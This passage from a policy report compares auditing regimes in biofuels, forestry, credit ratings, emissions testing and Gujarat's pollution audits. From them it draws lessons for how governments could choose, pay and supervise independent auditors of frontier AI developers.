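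The ISEAL Alliance, an association of sustainability standards, argues that recognition mainly increased the uptake of "low-bar" schemes. After 2009, some existing standards for crops such as sugar, soy and palm oil added a module covering the directive's criteria. Other organisations set up new schemes that covered those criteria and little else. ISEAL gives no figures for how much fuel each group certified. It also has an interest in this argument, because its members include three of the more demanding schemes. But the argument is plausible, because a producer that met a stricter standard got the same official benefit as one that met the minimum.

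This fits the earlier model, in which companies end up meeting only the minimum standard. In biofuels, the minimum in practice was also lower than the official one, because nobody checked that the schemes enforced it. California could repeat this mistake under SB 813, because auditors would not have to tell the state what they find.

ISEAL wants governments to offer tax reductions or subsidies to companies that use stricter schemes. It also cites an analysis by the conservation group WWF, which found that schemes tended to have stricter requirements when a wide range of interest groups helped run them. The Court recommended that the Commission check schemes for conflicts of interest before recognising them. A government can assess who controls a scheme more easily than every technical rule, but a balanced board does not guarantee good inspections.

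The EU has since raised the minimum emissions cut. Under the 2018 version of the directive, fuel from plants that opened in 2021 or later must cut emissions by at least 65%, with lower thresholds for older plants, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s support for sustainable biofuels in transport* (2023). Raising the minimum is a good way to get larger cuts from companies that do only what is required, but it does not help if a supplier lies about where its oil came from.

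Fraud remained a concern in 2025. Industry participants said in Argus Media's *ISCC aware EU mulling certification recognition* (2025) that an EU committee was considering in March whether to suspend, for two and a half years, the compulsory acceptance of waste-based biofuel certificates from International Sustainability and Carbon Certification (ISCC), one of the recognised schemes. Each member state would have been free to accept or reject the certificates, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU scrutinizes fraud in certification of biofuels*. Agence Europe's *European Commission not yet taken decision on suspension of ISCC EU certification* linked the discussions to an investigation into alleged fraud involving biofuel from China. The Commission said it had not made a decision.

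ISCC said the plan had no legal basis. ENGINE's *EU weighs ISCC EU certification suspension amid biofuel fraud concerns* reported that ISCC also argued a suspension would reduce the supply of waste-based biofuel and make it harder for fuel suppliers to meet legal blending requirements. ISCC had an interest in saying so, but the problem is real. Having several schemes may not make it much easier to punish one that certifies much of the supply, at least until the others can take on its customers.

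Some member states set their own requirements rather than wait for the Commission to supervise the schemes. By 2016, Germany required inspection firms based there to let officials attend any of their inspections, and to pay the officials' travel costs if the inspection was abroad. The Court criticised such national requirements for undermining a common European system. The objection is fair, but Germany was at least watching inspectors at work. Germany is still adding safeguards. In autumn 2026, its Cabinet decided to amend the country's biofuel rules, and an association that promotes oil and protein crops welcomed the change as a way to prevent fraud, according to Biofuels International's *UFOP welcomes Cabinet’s move to strengthen biofuel fraud prevention* (2026).

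### Forestry programmes that both became stricter

Competition between schemes does not always lower standards. In the United States, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which environmental groups founded, competes with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which the forest industry's national association set up as an alternative more favorable to the industry. Together they cover about a third of the country's commercially harvested timberland.

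Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, compared the two programmes' written rules on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether competition raised or lowered standards, often because they measured different things. Judge-Lord and his co-authors therefore separated three aspects of a standard:

- scope, or which issues it covers
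- prescriptiveness, or how far it sets specific, mandatory requirements on those issues
- performance level, or how much those requirements demand

For example, two programmes might both cover logging near streams. One might only require a company to have a policy on it, while the other forbids logging within a fixed distance of the water. If both set a distance, it might be 10 metres in one and 50 in the other.

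The two programmes covered much the same issues throughout the period, and both added carbon emissions in 2010. Both also became more prescriptive, but the FSC did so faster, so the gap between them grew. The FSC's new requirements were more likely to cost companies money, whereas many of the SFI's might have benefited them. For example, the FSC expected companies to survey for vulnerable species or assume that they were present, while the SFI expected companies to protect them at known sites. The SFI's rule costs a company less if it has not searched thoroughly, because it then knows of fewer sites to protect.

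This is evidence against a simple race to the bottom, in which the easier programme weakens the stricter one, but it does not show that competition raised the standards. The SFI might have become stricter still without a rival, or it might never have existed. Judge-Lord and colleagues also studied only the written rules, not how rigorously auditors applied them.

Forestry is also weak evidence about the effects of official endorsement, because the programmes get their authority mainly from buyers who demand certified products. A buyer that thinks the SFI is too lenient can insist on FSC timber, which gives the FSC a reason to stay stricter. If a government gave both certificates the same legal benefit, landowners would have less reason to choose the FSC.

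The three aspects of a standard are also useful for comparing AI schemes. Two developers' safety frameworks could both cover every topic that California's SB 53 requires, and so look equal on a count of topics, even if one commits its developer to halt a dangerous project and the other commits its developer to very little.

### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

American financial rules gave some credit ratings legal effect. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, designated certain rating agencies, and other rules then relied on their ratings. The amount of capital that banks and insurers had to hold depended on how agencies rated their bonds. Some investors could buy only "investment grade" bonds, rated BBB− or higher, so they could not buy a bond rated one step lower, at BB+.

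The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. In 2008, Standard & Poor's charged up to 0.0425% of a bond's value for most transactions, or $212,500 for a $500 million bond. The issuer wants a high rating because it makes borrowing cheaper, while the investors who need an accurate rating generally don't choose the agency or pay for its work.

Ten credit rating agencies had official designation by 2008, but Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch had over 90% of the market. Fitch had been much smaller than the other two until it began a series of mergers in 1997. Its share of bond ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Many politicians and regulators thought more competition would improve ratings.

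Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found the opposite. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare how Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated companies as competition from Fitch increased. They used data from 1995 to 2006 and controlled for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in a given year.

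Ratings from the two older agencies rose where Fitch gained share. A typical increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, or about one in nine after further adjustments for each company's finances. The ratings also became less informative. Their relationship with bond yields, which reflect how risky investors think a bond is, was about a third weaker in industries where competition among rating agencies was high than in those where it was low.

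The ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. Financial rules relied on the distinction between investment-grade companies and those rated lower. In one analysis, the lower-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something other than competition might explain the pattern. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's share was not linked to how much companies in an industry borrowed or how profitable they were. Defaults were no harder to predict from companies' accounts where Fitch was strong, so those industries were probably not more opaque. The other two agencies tended to give lower ratings to the individual bonds that Fitch also rated, which would make the overall rise in ratings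 harder to find. These checks make it more likely that competition was the cause, but they do not prove it.

Becker and Milbourn think that competition made rating agencies more generous by reducing the value of a good reputation. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $1 million by being generous, with a 10% chance that investors notice and it loses its future profits. If those profits are worth $15 million, being generous costs it $1.5 million on average, so it stays strict. If a new rival cuts them to $8 million, the average cost falls to $0.8 million and being generous becomes profitable. Scheme shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated almost every corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid. An issuer could add a rating from Fitch but could not avoid being rated by the other two.

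This is a problem for governments that hope to prevent leniency just by limiting companies' choice of auditor. An auditor may be lenient with a company to protect its other business with that company, or because its reputation is no longer worth much. The study does not isolate the effect of official endorsement, because the designated agencies' ratings had legal force throughout the period. If Partnoy is right that issuers were buying "regulatory licenses", the agencies would also have lost less business when their ratings became less accurate.

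The effect of having several raters also depends on how users combine their ratings. Until July 2005, a major bond index run by Lehman Brothers used the lower of the ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, so a bond counted as "junk" if either agency rated it below investment grade. The index then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings, so a bond that only one of the first two agencies had rated investment grade could now qualify if Fitch did too. A government that recognises several AI auditors could follow the earlier rule by asking for two audits and acting on the worse result. This would make a lenient auditor less useful to a developer, but it would also take up more of evaluators' scarce time and might delay harmless models.

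Competition has had better results in some related markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that competition improved the work of stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by the investors who use their recommendations. Analysts also make short-term predictions, so investors soon learn who was right. Another study found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when Standard & Poor's began to compete with the established agency, A.M. Best. A second agency may therefore help even if a third does harm. However, the insurance study relied on a particular model of what accurate ratings should look like.

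### Emissions tests with one standard and many inspectors

Even when every inspector has to use the same standard, inspectors can compete for customers by being lenient, as New York's vehicle emissions tests show. The state licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to run the tests, and drivers can go to any station that serves the public. The state also sets the price, which at the time was about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Since stations can't offer a lower price, one way they can attract drivers is by passing cars that should fail.

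*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. On average, a station had 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. The analysis accounted for each car's make, model, age, mileage and location.

Each additional rival station nearby raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. That is small beside an average pass rate of 93%, although the first rival seemed to have about three times the effect of the overall estimate. Bennett and colleagues calculated that at least 39,000 more tests would have failed if no station had a rival nearby, which is about 2% of all failures in the period. The harm may be larger than that figure suggests, because other research found that the dirtiest 5% of cars produced about half of all vehicle emissions.

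Stations had a financial reason to be lenient. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and the station might also lose repair work worth much more than the test fee. Competition affected new stations, which had few regular customers, more than established ones. Each additional nearby rival raised the pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points at new stations and 0.07 at established ones.

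Two comparisons suggest that pressure from customers made stations more lenient when there were more other stations nearby. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and universities, did not become more lenient. The effect also almost disappeared for newer cars, whose tests were harder to manipulate.

A small difference in the rules made the test harder to cheat for newer cars. An inspector plugs into the car's computer, which stores a code when it detects a fault. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has finished checking the engine. The car must then be driven for some time before the indicators are ready again. New York allowed two unready indicators on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage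 points for the older cars but had almost no effect for the newer ones.

In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of inspection stations, including at least one of each, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Even so, competition was linked to leniency in the same period. Supervision may have kept the effect small, but the study cannot show what would have happened without it. Bennett and his co-authors also warn that they cannot be certain competition caused the higher pass rates, because stations choose where to open.

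### When competition works better, and how far this applies to AI

The four industries differ in how much competition there was, what made a certificate valuable and how easily anyone could discover a mistake.

| | Biofuels | Forestry | Credit ratings | Emissions tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | 19 recognised schemes by the end of 2015 | Two programmes | Three large agencies | 11,423 licensed stations |
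| Main value of a certificate | Proof of compliance throughout the EU | Access to buyers who demand certified products | Cheaper borrowing and access to restricted investors | Meeting a legal duty |
| How a mistake comes to light | Someone traces the raw material | Someone compares the rules or visits the forest | The company defaults, perhaps years later | Someone repeats the test honestly |
| Outcome | Weak checks and, according to ISEAL, uptake mainly of minimal schemes | Both programmes became more prescriptive and the gap grew | Higher and less informative ratings | Slightly more passes, mainly for older cars |

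Competition worked best where somebody with influence over the certifier wanted it to be strict. In forestry, buyers could insist on the tougher label, and investors could reward stock analysts for accuracy. New York drivers wanted to pass their emissions tests, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no say in which station did the testing. AI falls between these cases. A bank that buys a model has good reason to want an honest audit of whether the model leaks customers' data, but much less reason to pay for a strict audit of whether it could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Schemes that cover both risks may therefore compete to be rigorous about data leaks and lenient about weapons.

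Tests that leave inspectors little discretion also help. New York reduced the effect of competition by allowing one unready indicator instead of two, without changing who chose or paid the inspectors. AI auditors have much more discretion, because experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities and how much risk is acceptable. A lenient auditor could choose easier questions, stop testing sooner or interpret an ambiguous result generously, and each decision might look reasonable. Governments can make some parts of an audit more precise now, such as which models it covers and how much access the auditor gets. If they specify the tests too early, developers may learn to pass tests that no longer measure the danger.

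Unsettled standards are also the best argument for allowing several schemes. The forestry programmes tried different rules, and outsiders could compare them. AI schemes could do the same with different tests if they publish enough about their methods and results for others to see which tests work. The comparison would be much less useful if each scheme kept its failures confidential, as the biofuel inspectors often could.

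AI differs most from the other industries in how little feedback there will be on auditors' judgments. Becker and Milbourn could check credit ratings against defaults because about 1% of their nearly 19,000 yearly observations of companies ended in default within three years, or roughly 190 cases. Even with that much evidence, the quality of ratings seems to have declined for years while regulators were still calling for more competition. AI auditors can't be compared this way, because there won't be 190 AI catastrophes to check their judgments against.

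Governments would have to create much of that feedback themselves, for instance by repeating some of the auditors' tests. New York could send an undercover car to an inspection station for very little money. Repeating an audit of a frontier model takes scarce experts and weeks of work, but there are far fewer models to check than cars.

The evidence on competition between schemes is only suggestive, but it justifies some caution. None of these industries had a controlled experiment like the one researchers ran with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Still, a government that gives every recognised AI scheme the same reward, lets developers choose among them and checks only the paperwork would be copying the European biofuel system in a field where mistakes are harder to detect.

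## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditors

A government can endorse a demanding standard and still get unreliable audits, because the audited company often controls how they are done. A developer may choose its auditor, negotiate the fee, decide which models and records the auditor sees, and hire someone else the next year. An auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to be lenient.

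This pressure affects honest auditors too. McAllister draws on research into financial auditing, which found that ambiguous rules allow bias, that auditors come to identify with their clients' interests, and that the benefit of a favourable opinion is immediate while the harm from a wrong one is distant and uncertain. The first finding is relevant to frontier AI, where there is plenty of ambiguity.

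Limited access is a separate problem, because even an auditor that reports truthfully may have seen very little. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, published in November 2026, cites reports that developers have restricted evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded results at very short notice. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This should let evaluators see more, but disagreements over what they may publish had already begun.

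Official endorsement has so far changed little about how auditors are chosen and paid. Signatories to the White House Accord hire their own auditors. SB 813 bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor who complies can still worry about losing next year's contract.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies lose this control comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required many factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons each year and reported to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under rules that looked strict, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

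The plants still chose and paid the auditors, and everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants typically paid about 24,000 (roughly $480 at the time), so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010, and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

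1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

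The researchers also rechecked some plants audited under the old rules and found widespread false reporting. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit, but 59% were over it when rechecked. Auditors reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant would pass without standing out, but only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

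The new rules cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors volunteering for the experiment. Some dishonesty remained. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

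Emissions also fell at plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Its size is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old rules affected the comparison. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

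The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the board was much harsher on extreme pollution than on small violations. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For pollution less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. An honest audit was therefore a much greater threat to a very dirty plant than to one slightly over the limit. Honest AI audits would probably have a similarly uneven effect if officials acted only on the most alarming findings.

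### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues could not determine which of the four changes caused the results, because every plant under the new rules got three of them from the start and the fourth, the bonus, in the second year. They had too few plants to test each change separately.

The researchers found some evidence that the bonus mattered. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Something else could have changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main result. They also found tentative evidence that the rechecks mattered. When they began rechecking plants under the old rules near the end of the experiment, auditors who had just had a client rechecked reported more accurately at those plants.

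Higher pay alone is unlikely to have worked. The new system paid auditors about 21,000 rupees more than the old one, but taking the measurements properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them. Without checks, an auditor would have made more money by keeping the higher fee and inventing the readings.

The changes also seem to depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when officials recheck some of the work. If officials assign the auditors but let the fee fall below the cost of an audit, the auditors cannot afford to do the job. A government that copied only one of the four changes should not expect false reports to fall by close to 80%.

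Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the experimenters' own research network, J-PAL, describes software that assigns auditors automatically, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed price. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

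AI audits are harder to recheck than measurements of factory emissions. If two engineers measure the same chimney with the same instrument ten days apart, a large gap between their readings is suspicious. But competent evaluators who test the same AI model with different questions can disagree in good faith about how dangerous it is. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit frontier developers better than a new auditor every year.

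### Government examiners first, private auditors later

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a plan in August 2026 that would bring in private auditors gradually. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards in five areas:

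- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- models that act outside human control

In each area, the work could pass through three phases.

| Phase | First examiner | Second examiner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government | None |
| 2 | Government | An accredited IVO that the developer chooses |
| 3 | An accredited IVO that the developer chooses | An accredited IVO that the government assigns |

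An area would move to the next phase only after the regulator certified, against fixed criteria, that there were enough accredited IVOs. If there were never enough, government examiners would continue their work.

The second examiner makes leniency easier to spot. A developer could still pick a friendly IVO in the third phase, but a marked difference between the two examinations would trigger a review, and an IVO that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. Both IVOs could miss the same danger, especially if they used similar methods. Partly for this reason, the government would keep doing some examinations itself in every area and every phase.

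Developers would pay through a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also cap the share of an IVO's income that could come from any one developer, rotate the examiners, and restrict moves between working for developers and examining them.

An IVO could eventually check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but ARI would always leave the government to judge whether the framework is good enough.

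ARI has a sensible answer to the shortage of good auditors, but its plan depends on the government hiring many of them itself. It proposes special hiring powers, perhaps through a national laboratory. If Congress didn't provide the money, examinations in the first phase would be weak, and there would be no private auditors to make up for it. The third phase would also need a lot of people, because examining five developers twice in each of five areas would take 50 examinations per round, although one IVO could handle several.

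The threat of lawsuits can also give IVOs a reason to be careful. ARI would allow them some protection from lawsuits while government examiners covered the same area, then reduce it as the public came to depend on the IVOs' work. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have protected IVOs from every lawsuit except those over wilful misconduct, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*. People injured by an IVO's carelessness would then have had little legal recourse against it.

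### A fund that chooses the auditor

*Key Institutional Considerations* would remove the developer's choice of IVO. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would select, assign and pay the IVOs. The administrator would work within the body that licenses IVOs but have its own governance.

IVOs would bid for each job by submitting a plan that set out the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee would first exclude bidders without the necessary skills and security, then compare prices. The company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The IVO would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with no extra money for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the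 original IVO could block.

Governments can make companies pay for a review without letting them choose the reviewer. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of their products. Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

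A fund administrator could favour certain IVOs or send the harshest one to an unpopular developer. Gujarat avoided this by using software to assign auditors at random. The fund would instead match IVOs to jobs by expertise, which makes sense when few people can test a model for a particular danger. When several IVOs qualified, it would use rotation or competitive selection. Publishing the reasons for each assignment would make favouritism easier to spot.

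### When the auditor cannot see enough

Changing who pays an auditor does not guarantee the auditor access to the evidence it needs. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a developer protects its model weights from theft. The developer provides an impressive security policy but withholds the records of who has copied the weights. If the auditor can only pass or fail the developer, it may feel obliged to pass it because it has found no evidence of a breach, and the developer then benefits from withholding the records.

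*Key Institutional Considerations* therefore proposes that "insufficient evidence" be a valid finding. Before starting, the IVO would list the evidence it needed, and the licensing body would check that the request was proportionate. A company that objected could offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If important evidence was still missing at the end, the IVO would say which questions it could not answer and why. AB 1405's requirement to list gaps in access is a milder version, since an auditor can list gaps and still reach a favourable conclusion.

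A finding of "insufficient evidence" is useful only if it has consequences. If the law only requires developers to undergo an audit, a company could receive that finding every year and still comply. Companies would have a strong reason to hand over the records if the law rewarded only those that pass. Auditors could also misuse the finding to avoid giving a client bad news, so officials would need to check whether the auditors had asked for the right evidence and pursued it.

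Sometimes the audited organisation does not have the evidence itself. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data from its automated system, and failed to provide credible, complete and timely data when the state's auditor general asked. A hospital using a frontier model could have the same difficulty. The IVO proposal would therefore require developers to give relevant information, under security controls, to auditors of their customers' systems.

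### Rules on independence

Independence rules cost less than a new system for assigning auditors and are easier to pass. AB 1405 already bars auditors with certain conflicts of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes also excluding evaluators who own shares in the company, or whose close relatives do, and banning IVOs from selling advice on how to fix the faults they find. The ban on selling advice resembles American rules for financial auditors, who might otherwise be lenient with a client to protect more profitable consulting work.

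These rules deal well with conflicts of interest that can be listed on a form. They do less about the friends, former employers and opinions about which risks matter that evaluators and developers often share in a small field. Gujarat's old rules limited how long an auditor could work for one plant and threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their certification, yet false reporting was routine because the plants still paid the auditors and officials rarely checked the work. Independence rules are worth having, but they are a poor substitute for changing who chooses the auditor.

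### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Another approach is to make whoever assesses the risk lose money when the assessment is wrong. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that IVOs chosen and paid by developers have a financial incentive that can conflict with high safety standards. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay claims from its own capital, while an IVO that made the same mistake might lose only a client or its licence.

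Suppose a developer must carry insurance that pays up to $1 billion, and a safeguard costing $5 million a year would cut the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would reduce the insurer's average payouts by $10 million a year, so the insurer has good reason to require it or charge much more without it. Officials don't have to design a test or decide which safeguard is best.

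Relying on insurers to demand safeguards works less well for the worst disasters, because policy limits cap what insurers pay. If an accident would cost $50 billion and the policy limit is $1 billion, the insurer pays only $1 billion. A $5 million safeguard that cut the accident's annual chance from 0.2% to 0.1% would prevent $50 million a year in expected damage but save the insurer only $1 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it. Raising the limit to $50 billion would correct the incentive in theory, but insurers may refuse to sell such a policy. They have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price, and a single disaster could bankrupt them.

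Competition between insurers could also be a problem, because the developer still chooses its insurer. An insurer that ignored a 0.2% annual chance of disaster and charged too little would have a 98% chance of going ten years without a claim. During that time, it could win customers from more careful rivals.

Compulsory insurance is therefore more promising for costly but fairly frequent accidents, such as data leaks or failures in customers' systems. It also depends on developers being liable. If a safety certificate protected a developer from lawsuits, its insurer would have few claims to pay and little reason to care whether the certificate was deserved. For catastrophic risks, a government would still need auditors who answered to it.

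### Approving auditors and checking their work

McAllister's study of eight American programmes shows that officials still have much work to do after they delegate inspections. In a trial with imported farmed shrimp, the FDA asked six certifiers to assess their own qualifications. With few exceptions, they reported meeting most of the requirements. When FDA staff visited the certifiers' offices, they found that most certifiers did not fully meet the majority of the requirements.

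The FDA then watched 28 audits and found only four in which the auditor showed an understanding of how to identify and control the food-safety hazards. Some auditors used other countries' standards, although the FDA had told them which ones to apply. An agency that approved auditors from their applications alone would have missed these problems. California should watch applicants at work before it designates them as IVOs, because a well-written description of a test is weak evidence that the applicant can run it.

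The Federal Communications Commission had a much better experience with private certifiers of telecommunications equipment, which issued 13,427 of the 13,645 approvals in 2011. Companies used them willingly because they often approved products in a few days, when approval had once taken 30 to 90 days. The commission oversaw over four times as many approvals as it had about fifteen years earlier, with roughly the same seven to ten staff.

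By contrast, private inspectors of medical device factories carried out only 80 independent inspections in eight years, although about 8,000 manufacturers were eligible. Manufacturers had to pay for these inspections, while the FDA's own were free, and a bad result could lead to further action against them. AI developers could avoid voluntary audits for the same reasons.

The communications commission also kept some work for itself by barring private certifiers from approving certain new technologies until it had published a procedure for measuring them. A similar rule would be useful for AI because a government could let IVOs run established tests, such as routine checks of a company's security, while its own experts handled new dangers that had no reliable test. But much of what matters at a frontier developer is new, so the government would still have to do the hardest part of the job.

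Governments also have to check auditors regularly after approving them. The US Department of Agriculture relies on private certifiers to inspect organic farms, but its inspector general found in 2010 that five of the 44 foreign certifiers had never received the required on-site review. Another 24 had waited more than two years for one. Certifiers had developed different ideas about what counted as a serious violation. The department's organic programme had just nine staff in 2007.

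Rechecking a random sample of audits is a good start, but the right share to recheck depends on how many audits each auditor does. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, an auditor who falsified ten audits would have about an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked, while an IVO that falsified two would have only a 36% chance. A government overseeing a few large AI audits should therefore recheck a much larger share, though it could repeat selected tests instead of the whole audit. *Key Institutional Considerations* also proposes rechecking audits with especially serious consequences and any that attracted credible complaints.

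To recheck auditors' work, the government needs legal access to the audited companies as well as the auditors. Some shrimp businesses refused to let FDA officials accompany the certifiers, so the agency considered making such access a condition of accreditation. The government also needs to require surprise visits, because, as McAllister points out, private certifiers otherwise have little reason to risk offending their clients by arriving unannounced.

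### Who gets the report

In private certification, the auditor normally gives its report to the client and tells others little more than whether the client passed, but a regulator needs much more information. In an FDA trial with Canada, private inspectors of medical device factories submitted reports of three to 20 pages, and the FDA concluded that it needed more detail. When such inspections suggest a violation, the agency has to send its own staff to collect evidence before it can take formal action.

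American food law requires accredited laboratories to send certain test results directly to the FDA. Private auditors of imported food must also tell the agency immediately about conditions that could seriously endanger public health. ARI proposes a similar duty for examiners of frontier developers, which would cover imminent dangers that neither the official standard nor the company's framework had anticipated.

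Companies object that they will be less willing to hire auditors who report them to the government. A dairy industry group made this argument about food audits that companies commission for advice. The objection has some force where audits are voluntary, as under SB 813, because a developer might decide it is safer not to have one. It is much weaker where the law requires an audit. Officials could keep security details and trade secrets confidential while publishing the audit's scope, overall result and limitations.

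Confidentiality rules in private standards can also keep governments from getting the information they need to supervise auditors. When the Environmental Protection Agency wrote its rules for laboratories that test energy-efficient products, commenters told it that an international standard barred accreditors from sharing some of the information it wanted. The agency dropped one request but insisted on documents about laboratories' faults and the corrections made. A government that endorses a private AI standard should settle what accreditors must share with it before it recognises any auditors.

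Officials also need to act on the audit reports they receive. Manufacturers in Gujarat went to court to end the audit programme, complaining that the pollution board had never used the results. In 2010 the state's High Court kept the programme and ordered the board to act on the reports, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016). A similar rule could require an AI regulator to respond in writing to every serious finding by a set deadline.

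### Suspending and revoking approval

Withdrawing an auditor's approval can take years. The US workplace safety regulator recognises private laboratories that test electrical equipment. One of them, Curtis-Straus, came under the control of an investment firm that also owned 32% of a manufacturer whose products needed such testing. The regulator raised the conflict in 2007 but did not publish its preliminary decision to refuse renewal until 2011. McAllister found that it had still not made a final decision by 2013. Since the programme began, the regulator had revoked the recognition of two laboratories for poor work and denied one a renewal over its independence.

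Such delays would be dangerous in AI, where several generations of models could appear before officials removed a bad auditor. Smaller penalties are easier to impose quickly. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that an IVO be given a deadline to correct minor problems and be required to repeat unsupported work at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would receive no new assignments while officials reviewed its licence. An IVO should still be able to appeal, but officials would not have to let it audit new models in the meantime.

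Another advantage of letting a public body assign the work is that it can respond to early doubts about an IVO by giving it fewer or less important jobs. A government that only issues licences must either leave the IVO in business or start a long legal process. But the European biofuel schemes showed that penalties don't work if nobody is looking for violations.

### The people a government has to keep

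A regulator that relies on private auditors needs fewer inspectors, but the ones it keeps must be very good. For AI, it would need people who can repeat a dangerous-capability test and explain any difference between their result and an IVO's. It would also need computer security specialists, investigators who can tell whether a company's records match what it does, and lawyers who can build a legal case from a finding.

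The telecommunications programme ran with seven to ten people because its certifiers were mostly repeating settled measurements. AI auditing is closer to the shrimp trial. Visiting each certifier's headquarters took at least four FDA staff three to five days, or 72 to 120 staff days for all six certifiers, before the FDA had observed any audits. The FDA also concluded that a permanent programme would need more training for FDA staff and better computer systems for handling the results.

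These experts would lose their skills if they only read other people's reports. ARI would have government examiners conduct some full examinations themselves in every risk area, which would keep them up to date with new models and give them results to compare with the IVOs'. It would also let the government take over at short notice if an IVO failed.

Keeping such people will be expensive because AI companies and IVOs can offer them much higher salaries. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests that a body outside government could supervise the auditors, free of official pay limits and less exposed to political pressure. That might attract better staff, but the government would then be endorsing the supervisor as well as the auditors, and would still need some experts of its own to judge whether the supervisor was doing its job.

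## What changes when only a handful of companies are regulated

Supervising auditors takes expensive experts, but frontier AI has few companies for them to examine. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which analyzes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. With so few, each developer matters more to its auditor and to the economy, and officials have fewer results to judge the auditors by. But officials can watch five companies much more closely than they could watch 200.

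### Auditors that cannot afford to lose a client

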